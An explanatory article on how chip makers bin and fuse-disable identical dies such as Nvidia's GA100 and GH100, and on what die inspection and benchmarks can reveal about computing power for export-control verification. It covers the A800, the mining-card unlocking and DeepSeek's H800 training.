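# Disabled, binned and firmware-locked chips, and what inspecting a die can show about computing power

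## How identical dies become different products

A die is a piece of silicon, cut from a round wafer, that carries a chip's circuits. Chip makers commonly sell dies of one design under several product names, at different prices and with very different computing power. To do so, they switch off some of the processors, memory links or other circuits on the finished die, or limit how fast those circuits run. In a process called binning, they test each finished die and assign it to a product according to which parts work and how fast and efficiently those parts run.

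This makes it hard to judge a chip's computing power from the hardware alone, as an official enforcing export controls or an inspector under a future treaty might have to do. Under a microscope, two dies of one design look the same apart from some tiny fuses, even if the maker sells one of them with a fraction of the other's computing power. Nvidia, for example, uses a single die design for the H100 and the far weaker H20, an export version for China. The inspector has to find out how the maker imposed the restriction and who could lift it.

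That design, the GH100, measures 814 square millimetres and holds 80 billion transistors, according to *NVIDIA GH100* in TechPowerUp's hardware database. It is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip that runs many simple calculations at the same time, and it contains many copies of one processor block, the streaming multiprocessor (SM). The die has eight clusters of nine SM pairs, or 8 × 9 × 2 = 144 SMs. NVIDIA's H100 white paper gives the same number in a diagram title. The H100s that customers receive have fewer active SMs. The server module has 132, according to *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues, 2026), and the version on a plug-in PCIe card has 114, according to *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

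### From wafer to product

The factory prints the same circuit pattern onto every die on a wafer, which holds about sixty dies of the GH100's size. At this stage the dies are all GH100s, and they differ only through chance variations in manufacturing.

Wafer test comes next. Fine needles touch the contacts of each die in turn, and a tester feeds in signals and checks the outputs. A computer records the result as a bin number in a data file that maps the wafer. Operators once marked failed dies with a drop of ink instead. If the design uses laser-cut fuses, the maker cuts them at this stage, while the surface of the die is still exposed.

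A saw then separates the dies, and a packaging plant mounts the good ones on a small base with electrical contacts. Most AI chips for data centres also receive high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at this point, in stacks beside the processor die inside the package. Packaging therefore partly determines which product a die becomes. According to notes by Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, the full GH100 design supports six memory stacks through twelve memory controllers, whereas the H100 server module has five stacks and ten controllers. Adding memory that the plant left out is much harder than re-enabling a disabled processor, since someone would have to rebuild the package.

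After packaging, the maker tests the chip again, now at full speed and under realistic power and heat. *Virtualizing Hardware Processing Resources in a Processor*, an Nvidia patent text, describes how testing assigns a chip to a product. A tester runs the chip, and a computer compares the working parts with stored definitions of the company's products. If the chip fits none of them, the maker discards it or stores it in case a weaker product is introduced later. If it fits one, the tester blows fuses to disable the parts that the product should not use. A fuse here is a one-time-programmable element on the die that stores a setting. The tester also writes a small table that the chip's scheduler will use to group the remaining processors, and the chip is then marked as that product. Electrical fuses need only the right voltage on a contact, so a maker can set them at wafer test, at final test,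 or some at each.

According to the patent, a chip often qualifies for several products, and the computer can consider customer demand when choosing among them. Two dies with identical test results may therefore become different products because of what customers had ordered. A die has no product identity until the tester sets its fuses. Before then, no examination of a GH100 die could show whether it would become an H100 or an H20.

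The part numbers follow the same order. The patent text gives an invented example, XY102-300-A1, in which XY102 stands for the design and the middle number can stand for the feature set. *NVIDIA Ampere GA100 7 nm GPU Digital Floorplan Analysis*, a report by the commercial laboratory TechInsights, describes a die called GA102-A01 taken from a component called GA102-200-KD-A1, although the title names the GA100. The number that identifies the product is in the packaged component's name but not in the die's, so an inspector who has only the bare die does not have that label.

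A chip can also have fewer working circuits than its label implies. In early 2025 some buyers of new Nvidia graphics cards found that their chips lacked eight raster units, circuits that write finished pixels to memory. Morales reported in *Nvidia explains the missing ROPs* that Nvidia said the fault affected under 0.5% of cards across three models and blamed a production anomaly. TechPowerUp (2025) tested a Zotac card with the fault, which scored 22,621 in a graphics benchmark, 11% below the 25,439 scored by Nvidia's own card of the same model. The Zotac card had passed quality checks at both companies. TechPowerUp thought it unlikely that Nvidia could re-enable the units on cards already sold if fuses had disabled them, and Nvidia did offer replacement cards instead of a software repair.

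Software sets part of a chip's configuration after the chip has been fused and labelled. Firmware, the software on the board, starts the chip and manages its clock and power. A driver on the host computer lets other programs use the chip. Either can limit the chip to less than its fuses allow. A limit set by firmware is called a firmware lock, and other software might be able to remove it.

### Why makers switch parts off

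Manufacturing defects are the oldest reason. Suppose that defects fall on a wafer at random, with an average density of D per square centimetre. A die of area A then catches A × D of them on average, and the probability that it catches none is

Y = exp(−A × D).

Y is the yield, the share of dies good enough to sell, when the maker accepts only flawless ones. Kuruppu and colleagues use 0.15 defects per square centimetre as an example. At that density, a die of 1 square centimetre has a yield of exp(−0.15), or 86%. The GH100, at 8.14 square centimetres, has 1.22 defects on average and a yield of exp(−1.22), or 30%, so the maker would discard seven out of ten dies.

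Real defects tend to cluster, so they spoil fewer dies than the same number of defects would if they were spread out. A common refinement replaces the exponential with (α / (α + A × D))^α, where a small α means strong clustering. With α = 2, the flawless share of GH100 dies rises to 39%. As α grows, the result approaches that of the exponential.

Spare units make many of the rest usable. In an illustrative case, SMs fill half of the die and each defect in that half ruins one pair of SMs. A product that needs only 66 of the 72 pairs can lose six, and dies with more than six such defects hardly ever occur at this density. Only a defect in the other half still makes the die unusable, so the yield rises from exp(−1.22) to about exp(−0.61), or from 30% to 54%. Makers can add spares to the other half as well. In another patent, *Defect tolerant redundancy*, a tester counts the faulty blocks in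 a group and programs the chip to work around them if the group has enough spares. The trade site SemiAccurate points out that spares add area, which raises the cost of each chip and can even lower the yield. In the formula, the yield falls as the area A in the exponent grows.

The same arithmetic suggests that many disabled processors work. If an average GH100 die has about 1.2 defects, then defects explain only one or two of the six SM pairs disabled on every H100 server module, and Nvidia would be disabling several good pairs on most of these chips. The mismatch is larger for the PCIe card, which has fifteen pairs disabled. The defect density is only an example figure, and processors can fail for reasons other than point defects, so this estimate can't establish how many good pairs are disabled on any particular chip. But one claim in the Nvidia patent explicitly covers making functional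 processors inaccessible so that a chip matches its product class.

Nvidia disables some working units partly because programmers want every chip of one product to behave alike, although defects fall in different places on each. Fan and colleagues mapped the active SMs on 28 H200s, a later product from the GH100 die with 132 SMs enabled. On 23 of them, six clusters had 16 active SMs and two had all 18. The other five chips had three other patterns, and one of these chips had a cluster with only 10 active SMs. All 28 expose 132 SMs to software. The patent calls the common layout that a product presents to software its "Skyline", and gives an example in which 63 different patterns of surviving units qualify as one product. Allowing more patterns lets the maker sell more of its dies, but it must limit the better ones to what the worst can offer.

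Speed and power are another reason identical dies become different products. A processor can compute correctly and still be too slow, or leak so much current that it heats the chip. SemiAccurate describes makers sorting chips on several measures at once, such as how many processors run at 2.8 GHz while the chip draws less than 75 watts. The H100 server module has to stay within about 700 watts in sustained use, and the chip lowers its clock speed when a workload pushes it towards that limit. Switching off an inefficient processor can leave more power for the others.

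Market demand is another reason to disable parts of a die. A maker with more good dies than buyers at the top price can disable working parts in some of them to fill orders for a cheaper product, without cutting the price of the expensive one. Export rules also create market segments, which are defined by a legal threshold rather than the customer's budget.

The reason a unit was disabled matters to an inspector because it affects whether the unit could still be used. A unit with a broken circuit will never compute, whatever anyone does to the fuses. A slow or leaky unit might run if its owner accepts a lower clock speed or higher power consumption. A unit that the maker disabled to fit a price list or a regulation probably works as well as the enabled units beside it. All three kinds look alike in a photograph of the die, and the fuse that disables them stores the same bit.

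### The means of restriction

In most designs, a fuse disables a processor indirectly, by storing one bit that other circuits read and act on. The claims of *Defect tolerant redundancy* describe the simplest arrangement: a storage element, which may be a fuse, holds a bit that marks a circuit block as defective, and a selector passes on the output of a good block instead. In Nvidia's patent text, the disabled processors stay on the die with all their transistors. Clamping circuits hold their outputs at fixed levels, so the rest of the chip behaves as if those processors did not exist, and the chip renumbers the remaining ones.

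Someone can therefore lift such a restriction without repairing the fuse, by changing the value that the clamping circuits read. The patent mentions an older Nvidia method in which software-writable registers in the fuse block disabled working processors until the chip's next full reset. Whether such a register could also re-enable processors depends on the design. If the circuit disables a processor when either the fuse or the register is set to disable it, software can disable more processors but cannot re-enable one that the fuse has disabled. If the register's value replaces the fuse's value, whoever controls the register can set how many processors are enabled.

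In the patent text's newer method, the scheduler stops sending work to some processors, which stay powered and ready for use. Software can reverse this without a full reset.

The table compares the main ways of restricting a chip. The entries describe typical designs, and individual chips vary.

| Means | How it works | When the maker sets it | Physical trace | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
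| Laser-cut fuse | A laser burns through a thin link on the die | At wafer test, before packaging | Yes, a cut that an optical microscope can usually show | In practice nobody; a specialist laboratory might rejoin a link on a single chip |
| Electrical fuse (eFuse) | A strong current displaces material in a narrow link until its resistance rises | At wafer test or final test, or later if the design allows it | Yes, but small and usually beneath other layers | Nobody restores the link; someone who can override the stored bit gets the same result |
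| Antifuse | A voltage breaks through a thin insulator and leaves a conducting path | As for an eFuse | Yes, but harder to find than a blown eFuse | As for an eFuse |
| Setting on the package or board | A resistor, wire or solder bridge fixes the voltage on a contact, which the chip reads at start-up | At packaging or board assembly | On the package or board, none on the die | An owner with soldering tools who knows which contact matters |
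| Firmware | Code on the chip or board limits the active units, the clock or the power | At board assembly, and again at each update | None on the die; the code sits in a memory | The maker, or an owner if the chip accepts altered code |
| Driver | Software on the host computer withholds a function or slows it | At installation, and again at each update | None on the chip or board | The maker, or anyone who can alter or replace the driver |

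The rows can depend on one another, as when a firmware lock relies on fuses. Many chips use fuses to store a fingerprint of the maker's cryptographic key and reject any firmware that lacks the maker's signature. The owner of such a chip can lift a firmware lock only if the signature check has a flaw, while the maker can lift it with an ordinary update.

It can also be hard to tell from outside which method is restricting a chip. On the H200, a small set of SMs never runs jobs that tie more than two SMs closely together. Fan and colleagues found this even on a chip where those SMs had plenty of active neighbours in their cluster and should have been able to take part. They attribute the block to the driver or to firmware on the chip. The patent text describes a table with the same effect, which the maker writes into the chip during testing. The researchers had full use of the hardware and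 could measure the restriction exactly, but they could not tell where it was stored, and a photograph of the die would not have shown it.

### What a benchmark and a die image can show

Two terms keep the quantities apart. Enabled capability is the performance a chip delivers as currently configured. Full-die capability is the performance the same die would deliver with every working unit enabled at its normal speed. The peak of either follows from

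P = N × k × f,

where N is the number of processors, k the number of operations each completes per clock cycle and f the number of cycles per second. If the maker has changed only N, the gap is modest. An H100 server module with 132 active SMs has a full-die count somewhere between 132 and 144, depending on how many of the dark SMs work, so it could gain 9% at most. The PCIe card, with 114, could gain up to 26%. Nvidia's older V100, with 80 SMs active out of 84, could gain 5%. Much larger gaps appear when the maker has also cut k, for example by slowing down one kind of arithmetic, or has held f low. Counting dark processors does not reveal either of those.

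A benchmark, a test program that measures how fast a chip completes known work, gives a lower bound on the chip's speed. A disabled unit, a setting that someone could quickly change, or the test itself may have kept the chip from running faster.

Kuruppu and colleagues found a clear case on the H100. They ran many small programs, each reporting which SM it ran on, and grouped them so that members of a group had to share a cluster. Singly or in pairs, the programs used all 132 SMs. In groups of four or eight, they used only 120 at a time and 124 different SMs over many repetitions. The layout that the chip presents to software explains both numbers. Four pairs of SMs stand alone and cannot host a group of four, which removes 8 SMs and leaves 124. Two of the clusters contain 18 SMs each, which do not divide evenly into fours or eights, so each cluster leaves 2 idle at any moment, and that gives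 120. An inspector who used the larger groups would have undercounted the chip's usable SMs by 9%.

Power limits can do more than that. The same researchers tested Wormhole, an AI chip from Tenstorrent with 64 cores and a limit of 85 watts. In its high-precision mode, the firmware cut the clock to 57% of normal when all 64 cores were busy, and the chip performed about 31 trillion operations per second, roughly half of what would be expected from its core count. In a less demanding mode it reached about 60 trillion. An owner who wanted a chip to look weak could use such settings. The H200 also has a mode that divides the chip between users, and Fan and colleagues found that splitting it into two parts of 64 and 60 SMs leaves 8 working SMs idle.

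A benchmark also measures only the parts of a chip that it uses. Nvidia said that the missing raster units on its graphics cards had no effect on AI work, so an AI benchmark would not have shown that those cards were incomplete.

Besides a chip's speed, software can recover which cluster each active SM belongs to. Fan and colleagues did this in under a minute per chip. They first noted which SMs could host a shared job, then placed the rest by checking which ones competed for the same data connection. A separate debugging tool gave the same results on every card they tested. Since each cluster starts with 18 SMs, the map also shows how many are inactive in each cluster, but not whether those SMs still work.

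Anyone who knows the architecture can count the repeated blocks in a good photograph of a die. TechPowerUp published annotated pictures of Nvidia's GB202, the die in the RTX 5090 graphics card, that show 192 SMs and 128 megabytes of cache memory, of which the card has 96 enabled. The number of units on the die is the largest N that any product made from it could have. A photograph does not show k or f, so to estimate performance the inspector has to take them from the maker's specifications or from tests on a less restricted product. The estimate will be too high for most dies, because it counts broken units as if they worked. It is not a strict upper bound, however, because an owner with better cooling may run the clock faster than the inspector assumed.

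Even reference works confuse the number of SMs built with the number enabled. The TechPowerUp database lists 18,432 arithmetic units for the GH100, which at 128 per SM is the full 144 SMs, but the same page gives the SM count as 132. The number of working SMs on the die in a particular H100 server module is between those figures. Finding it would require a way to switch on the disabled SMs and test them.

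## Nvidia's A100 die: from mining card to 124 processors

In 2026 a researcher switched on the disabled processors of an Nvidia die, the GA100, and found that most of them still worked. Nvidia introduced the GA100 in 2020, a generation before the GH100. It used the die in the A100, its main data-centre chip at the time, and later in the CMP 170HX, a card for mining cryptocurrency, and the A800, a version of the A100 for China. Boards of unknown origin with more active processors than the standard A100 have also appeared on the Chinese second-hand market.

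The GA100 die measures 826 square millimetres and holds 54.2 billion transistors (NVIDIA, 2020). It has 128 SMs, arranged in eight clusters of eight pairs, and twelve memory controllers that can serve six stacks of HBM. The table shows how much of this hardware each product makes available.

| Product | SMs enabled | Share of the 128 | Memory available as sold | Speed of links to other GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
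| A100 | 108 | 84% | 40 or 80 GB, in five stacks | 600 GB/s |
| A800 | 108 | 84% | 40 GB on the workstation card | 400 GB/s |
| CMP 170HX | 70 | 55% | 8 or 10 GB | Links unavailable |
| "A100 7936SP", smaller version | 124 | 97% | 40 GB, in five stacks | Not reported |
| "A100 7936SP", larger version | 124 | 97% | 96 GB, in six stacks | Not reported |

The A100 leaves out ten pairs of SMs, a whole cluster of eight plus two more. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* put this down to the low yield of such a large die, and guessed that Nvidia was keeping its best dies for later products. Yield alone is a doubtful explanation, because at the example density of 0.15 defects per square centimetre, a GA100 die has 1.24 defects on average, enough to ruin only one or two pairs.

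### The A800 and the limit on links

In October 2022 the US government began to require a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. Under *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, a chip needed a licence only if it met two thresholds. Its computing power, measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to have, or be "programmable to have", a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, not counting transfers to and from ordinary working memory.

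The A100 reached both. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its twelve NVLink connections each carry 50 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, for a total of 600 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia could have avoided the rule by getting the chip below either threshold. The A100 was only 4% above the first, so disabling three more pairs of SMs at the same clock speed would have brought it down to about 4,715. Nvidia chose to slow the links instead. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, reported that Chinese sellers were advertising the new chip, the A800, with a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second.

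The A800 kept the A100's processors. CRN's *Nvidia Revs North American Channel To Sell Workstation Version Of Banned-In-China A800* lists 6,912 arithmetic units for a later A800 card. At 64 per SM, that makes 108 SMs, the same number as in the A100. The card's listed speeds in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic also match the A100's. A benchmark that runs on one chip should therefore give the same result on either model. The A800's slower links matter when many chips share a job and have to exchange results, as in training a large AI model. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Lee that the A800 was a clear downgrade for a data centre that uses thousands of chips together.

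Nvidia told Lee that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". It made a slightly stronger claim to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, saying that the hardware itself ensures that the chip always meets the test. Both statements address the rule's phrase "programmable to have". Nvidia declined to tell Lee whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the chip.

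Nvidia doesn't appear to have published how it limited the links. The figure of 400 fits either eight links at full speed, with four switched off, or twelve links at two-thirds speed. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* guessed, without giving evidence, that Nvidia used a lock like the one that slowed mining on its GeForce graphics cards. Li, a reporter for the Chinese chip-trade site Ijiwei, wrote that the manufacturer TSMC would still make and package the A800, and that another Taiwanese company, King Yuan Electronics, would test it. A tester could have blown fuses at that stage to limit the links. According to Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU*, the GA100 does have fuses for its links, so Nvidia could have set the limit on the die, but this isn't evidence that it did.

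Nvidia's later sales are weak evidence that it could not restore full-speed links on finished A800 chips. In October 2023 the US government dropped the link threshold and tightened the rule in other ways, which barred the A800 from China because its processors still scored 4,992 on the rule's performance measure. CRN reported in November that Nvidia was redirecting A800s to the United States and other regions, where its partners were promoting an A800 workstation card. Most of these buyers could legally have had full-speed links, yet the card kept the limit of 400 gigabytes per second. However, an Nvidia product marketer told CRN that the company had planned the card "regardless of what happened to China", so it may simply have suited the workstation market.

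A technical note in the 2022 rule defined a chip's transfer rate as the highest figure the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so an exporter could classify the A800 from its data sheet. The rule's phrase "programmable to have" covered more than the data sheet, but the note gave no test for what a chip could be programmed to do.

### The mining card and its slowed arithmetic

The CMP 170HX went on sale in September 2021, when miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying graphics cards in large numbers. Mining Ethereum consisted mainly of repeatedly fetching data from memory, so a mining card needed fast memory and little else. Nvidia kept the memory speed close to the A100's, at 1,493 gigabytes per second against 1,555, and cut back almost everything else. The card has 70 SMs, 8 megabytes of shared cache compared with the A100's 40, and a slow connection to the host computer.

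Nvidia also slowed some of the arithmetic on the SMs it left enabled. Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, measured the effect on an 8 GB card to see whether discarded mining hardware could run AI programs. The card performed 0.39 trillion operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Its 70 SMs and clock speed should have allowed 12.6 trillion, 32 times as many.

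The circuits for this arithmetic were present and working. The restriction applied to one instruction that AI programs use constantly, the fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third in a single step. When Xing ran programs that avoided the instruction, the speed rose to 6.2 trillion operations per second, about half the theoretical figure. Such programs can't exceed half, because the theoretical figure counts a fused instruction as two operations, and multiplying and adding separately takes two steps.

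In the formula P = N × k × f, Nvidia left the top clock speed f at the A100's 1,410 megahertz, reduced N from the die's 128 SMs to 70, and divided k by 32 for fused 32-bit arithmetic. A full GA100 at that clock speed would perform 23.1 trillion 32-bit operations per second, about 59 times the benchmark result of 0.39 trillion. Counting the enabled SMs would explain less than a factor of two of this difference, because the rest comes from a setting that leaves every one of them visible and running.

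The restriction also varied with the type of number. In 16-bit arithmetic, two simple benchmarks showed no sign of a limit, and Xing estimates that the card can reach about 50 trillion operations per second. PyTorch, a framework that many AI developers use, reached only 6.3 trillion on the same card. Arithmetic on 32-bit integers was nearly unrestricted. In 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation, the card reached at most about 0.2 trillion of a theoretical 6.3 trillion, and Xing knew of no way to recover the rest. An inspector who tested the card with a single program could therefore report very high or very low performance, depending on the program.

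Xing then ran a small language model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which fits into 8 GB. Xing estimated the expected speeds by scaling down an A100's results according to the mining card's SM count or memory speed. The card processed prompts at 14 to 45% of the expected speed, even when the software avoided the slow instruction. Xing attributes the shortfall to the software's apparent inability to use the tensor cores, the units in each SM that multiply matrices. The card generated text, which depends more on memory, at 39 to 78% of the expected speed. Avoiding the instruction helped only with compressed versions of the model, and at best made prompt processing 2.3 times as fast.

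Xing changed only the programs, as anyone who writes software for a chip can do. The card itself was unchanged, and the restriction still applied to every program that used the instruction in the normal way.

### What the mining card was hiding

The card's specifications suggest that it has more memory than it makes available. Each HBM stack on a GA100 connects to the die through 1,024 data lines. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX 8 GB* lists a 4,096-bit memory connection for the smaller version of the card, and TechPowerUp's *CMP 170HX 10 GB* lists a 5,120-bit connection for the larger. These widths correspond to four and five stacks, with only 2 GB available in each. The stacks on an A100 hold 8 or 16 GB each.

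In 2026 hobbyists gained access to the rest of the memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* describes free software that exploits a security flaw in the chip to raise the 8 GB card to as much as 64 GB and the 10 GB card to 40 GB. These totals match four stacks of 16 GB and five of 8 GB. The software also lifts some of the limits on arithmetic and doubles the speed of the connection to the host computer. Tom's Hardware warns that results differ between cards because some of the hidden memory may be faulty. Even so, the price of used cards rose from around $250 to above $1,000 when the news spread.

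A user of Nvidia's developer forum posted measurements from eight unlocked cards under the title *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*. Nobody else seems to have checked them. In 32-bit arithmetic the cards reached 12.6 trillion operations per second, the theoretical value for 70 SMs. Xing's workaround had recovered only half of that. The tensor cores reached 163 trillion 16-bit operations per second. With 8-bit integers the cards reached only 44 trillion, although an A100 is twice as fast with 8-bit integers as with 16-bit numbers. So the software had removed some of the locks on arithmetic and left at least one in place.

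The 58 disabled SMs stayed off until a researcher who publishes under the name Kate found a physical attack that let her write to fuses Nvidia had meant to be unwritable after manufacture (TechRadar, *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*). Of the ten modified cards reported in IlSoftware.it's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX, una modifica sblocca 80 GB di memoria HBM*, nine reached 80 GB of memory, the same as the largest A100, and one stopped at 64 GB. The cards had between 120 and 126 working SMs, so 50 to 56 of the 58 disabled SMs were usable.

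The claim that such a card beats an A100 rests on one 16-bit benchmark, and TechRadar is cautious about it. A modified card reached 85.9 trillion operations per second and an A100 reached 72.5 trillion. The modified card was therefore 18% faster, and having 17% more SMs (126 instead of 108) would explain nearly all of that difference. Kate had not tested the tensor cores, the memory's error correction or the feature that divides the chip between users, and the links to other GPUs need further hardware work. The attack can take up to 48 hours per card, and a mistake cannot be undone. IlSoftware.it reports that she informed Nvidia before publishing, and that Nvidia had not commented publicly.

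Kate's result shows that a blown fuse on this die does not guarantee that a part stays disabled. On the GA100, blowing additional fuses can enable parts as well as disable them, according to Tom's Hardware. Someone who gets past the write protection can therefore undo the maker's restriction while every original fuse stays blown. The work did not require a large laboratory. Kate used inexpensive parts and had an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, design a circuit board for her.

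Tom's Hardware adds that Kate left any SM already marked as defective switched off. If that is accurate, the GA100 records which processors failed testing separately from which ones Nvidia disabled to create the product. An inspector who could read both records could estimate, without switching any processors on, how many more an owner could gain.

The number of working SMs also supports the estimate from defect density. On these ten cards, faults or other problems ruled out between one and four of the 64 SM pairs, while Nvidia had disabled 29 pairs to make the mining card. Each of the ten had more working SMs than an A100 uses, although Tom's Hardware describes the CMP 170HX as an outlet for dies that were not good enough for the A100. These dies may have failed in some other way. A die with faulty links could not become an A100 but would still work for mining, and Kate has not tested the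 links. Nvidia may also have used good dies to meet demand from miners, who were paying more than $4,000 a card.

How much computing power this could release depends on the number of cards. Nvidia reported $550 million in revenue from mining cards in its 2022 financial year. Xing divided that sum between the five models in three assumed ways and estimated that Nvidia sold 12,000 to 37,000 cards of this model. This is probably an underestimate because it leaves out sales in other years. If all of these cards resembled Kate's ten, they would have as many working SMs as 14,000 to 43,000 A100s. For comparison, the main section of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo has 13,824 GPUs, according to *LEONARDO* (2023). A benchmark of the cards as Nvidia sold them would have shown a small fraction of this computing power.

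The attack also weakens Nvidia's assurance about the A800, though it doesn't disprove it. The two products share a die, and the fuses that Kate learned to write include some for the links. If Nvidia used those fuses to slow the A800, a similar attack might restore the speed. But none of the published results involve an A800, and nobody has reported one running above 400 gigabytes per second. It is unclear whether a chip that can be altered only by a physical attack counts as "programmable" under the 2022 rule. The answer would no longer affect exports to China, because the A800 has needed a licence even at its rated speed since 2023.

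### The boards with 124 SMs

Before Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived, X user Jiacheng Liu found unusual A100 boards for sale second-hand in China. Tom's Hardware described them from screenshots of a program that reads a graphics card's specifications. The screenshots show 7,936 arithmetic units, or 124 SMs, and sellers called the boards "A100 7936SP". At the same top clock speed, a board with 124 SMs should be 15% faster than a standard A100.

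One version has 40 GB of memory in five stacks, like the smaller A100. The other has 96 GB in six stacks, and eBay sellers were asking $18,000 to $19,800 for it. They had blacked out its top clock speed in the screenshots. The boards come without a warranty or official driver support.

Tom's Hardware could not establish whether they were engineering samples that had left Nvidia's laboratory, a special model for one customer, or ordinary A100s that someone had secretly modified. Nvidia does make special models of the chip. The Leonardo supercomputer uses custom A100s with 64 GB of memory, a size that Nvidia doesn't offer in the standard product. Readers who commented on the article matched identification numbers in the screenshots to two obscure Nvidia products, the GRID A100A and A100B. This is only weak evidence that Nvidia made the variants itself, because it comes from anonymous comments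 and sellers' pictures.

The hardware also makes it less likely that the board is a modified A100. An A100 uses seven clusters, which hold at most 112 SMs, so a board with 124 SMs must have all eight clusters active. The 96 GB version also needs a sixth working memory stack, which is hard to add after packaging. None of Kate's mining cards had more than 80 GB, or five stacks. The circuit board has three power connectors, while the A100's has one.

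The boards are good evidence that GA100 dies with at least 124 working SMs exist and that someone enabled those SMs, but they are not evidence that anyone unlocked an A100 after Nvidia had sold it. Kate's later work on mining cards makes such an unlocking more plausible, though an A100 may have other protections.

### Telling the products apart

An inspector could recognise the GA100 from a photograph of the die and count 128 SMs, whichever product in the table the die came from. If the inspector assumed that all 128 were in use, the count would be 3% too high for a board with 124 SMs, 19% too high for an A100 and 83% too high for a mining card. The photograph would not show the slowed instruction on the mining card or the slower links on the A800.

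An inspector can also examine the memory in the package. Only the 96 GB board has six working stacks, but identifying them would take an X-ray or a similar method, because manufacturers sometimes fill an empty position with blank silicon that looks like memory from above. Measuring the stacks' capacity would show whether a mining card has more memory than advertised, since one sold with 8 GB can contain as much as an 80 GB A100. The chip markings are less useful because they identify the product Nvidia sold and don't change when an owner unlocks the card. TechPowerUp lists the part numbers of the chips on the two mining cards as GA100-105F-A1 and GA100-105A-A1.

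An inspector can also examine the circuit board. On the mining card, Nvidia left out components that twelve of the sixteen data lanes to the host computer need, so an inspector can see that restriction without a microscope. The 124-SM boards are recognizable by their three power connectors. But an owner can add missing components, and a skilled workshop can move a packaged chip to a different board.

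The A100 and the A800 are the hardest pair to tell apart, because they can have the same die, the same memory and the same number of active SMs. Without relying on the label, an inspector would have to connect two of the chips and measure how fast they exchange data. A result near 400 gigabytes per second would show how the links are set now, but not whether the owner could speed them up. To find that out, the inspector would need to know where Nvidia stored the limit. Tom's Hardware reports that the GA100's fuse settings can be read from a working card, which would avoid opening the package. The inspector would still need Nvidia to explain what each fuse does, and would have to trust the computer that reads them.

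## Nvidia's H100 die: the H800 and the H20

At first, Nvidia sold Chinese customers its next data-centre die, the GH100, as the H800, which differs from the H100 mainly in its slower links, just as the A800 differs from the A100. After the US government tightened its export rule in October 2023, Nvidia brought out the H20, which has fast links but far less computing power. Nvidia enabled only 78 of the H20's SMs and slowed the arithmetic that AI programs use most.

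All of these products use the same die, with its 144 SMs and 814 square millimetres.

| Product | SMs enabled | Share of the 144 | Main reductions from the full die |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server module | 132 | 92% | 12 SMs and one memory stack |
| H100 PCIe card | 114 | 79% | 30 SMs |
| H800 server module | 132 | 92% | As for the H100 module, plus slower links and slower 64-bit arithmetic |
| H20 | 78 | 54% | 66 SMs, plus much slower matrix and 64-bit arithmetic |

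The figures for the H20 are second-hand. Nvidia never disclosed its SM count, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* took its count of 78 from an entry for the chip in Geekbench 6, a general-purpose benchmark. Tom's Hardware found the chip's speeds in a reseller's listing before the chip went on sale, and Wccftech gives the same ones.

### Training a large model on the H800

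The H800's computing power far exceeds the 2022 rule's threshold of 4,800. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025), a study of how fast the chip executes individual instructions, lists a peak of 756.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the PCIe version, which gives a score of 756.5 × 16 = 12,104. The H800 fell outside the rule only because its links were slower. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, Nvidia cut the links' speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and reduced the chip's speed in 64-bit arithmetic.

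DeepSeek trained its V3 language model on 2,048 H800s. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 132 available SMs per chip, the same as on the H100 server module, and describes how the company worked within the limit on links.

The chips sit in servers of eight and exchange data inside a server over NVLink. InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, connects the servers. NVLink's 400 gigabytes per second counts both directions, so each chip can send at most 200, and about 160 in practice. It can send 50 over InfiniBand.

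V3's design requires a lot of communication between chips. Most of its layers contain 256 blocks called experts, and the model sends each token (a word or part of a word) to eight of them. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so the chips constantly have to send tokens to experts on other chips. This communication takes roughly as long as the computation.

To reduce the traffic, DeepSeek trained the model to choose each token's experts from at most four servers. If a token's eight experts were in eight different servers, a chip would have to send the token over InfiniBand eight times. With the limit, it sends at most four copies, and the chips that receive them pass them on over NVLink. DeepSeek also wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that lets each chip compute on one batch of data while another is in transit.

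The H800's reduced NVLink speed did not limit this traffic. NVLink carries 160 GB/s and InfiniBand 50 GB/s, so in the time InfiniBand takes to deliver a token to a server, NVLink can pass it on to about 3.2 experts. A token with eight experts in four servers needs only two per server on average. DeepSeek calculates that V3 could have used up to 13 experts per token with the same communication overhead.

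DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 SMs to handle communication, which left 15% of the chip's matrix units idle. It also avoided tensor parallelism during training, which splits single matrix multiplications between chips, because slow NVLink makes it inefficient. The export restriction did not cause all of this lost efficiency. A company with H100s on the same InfiniBand network would probably also limit traffic between servers and reserve some SMs to manage it.

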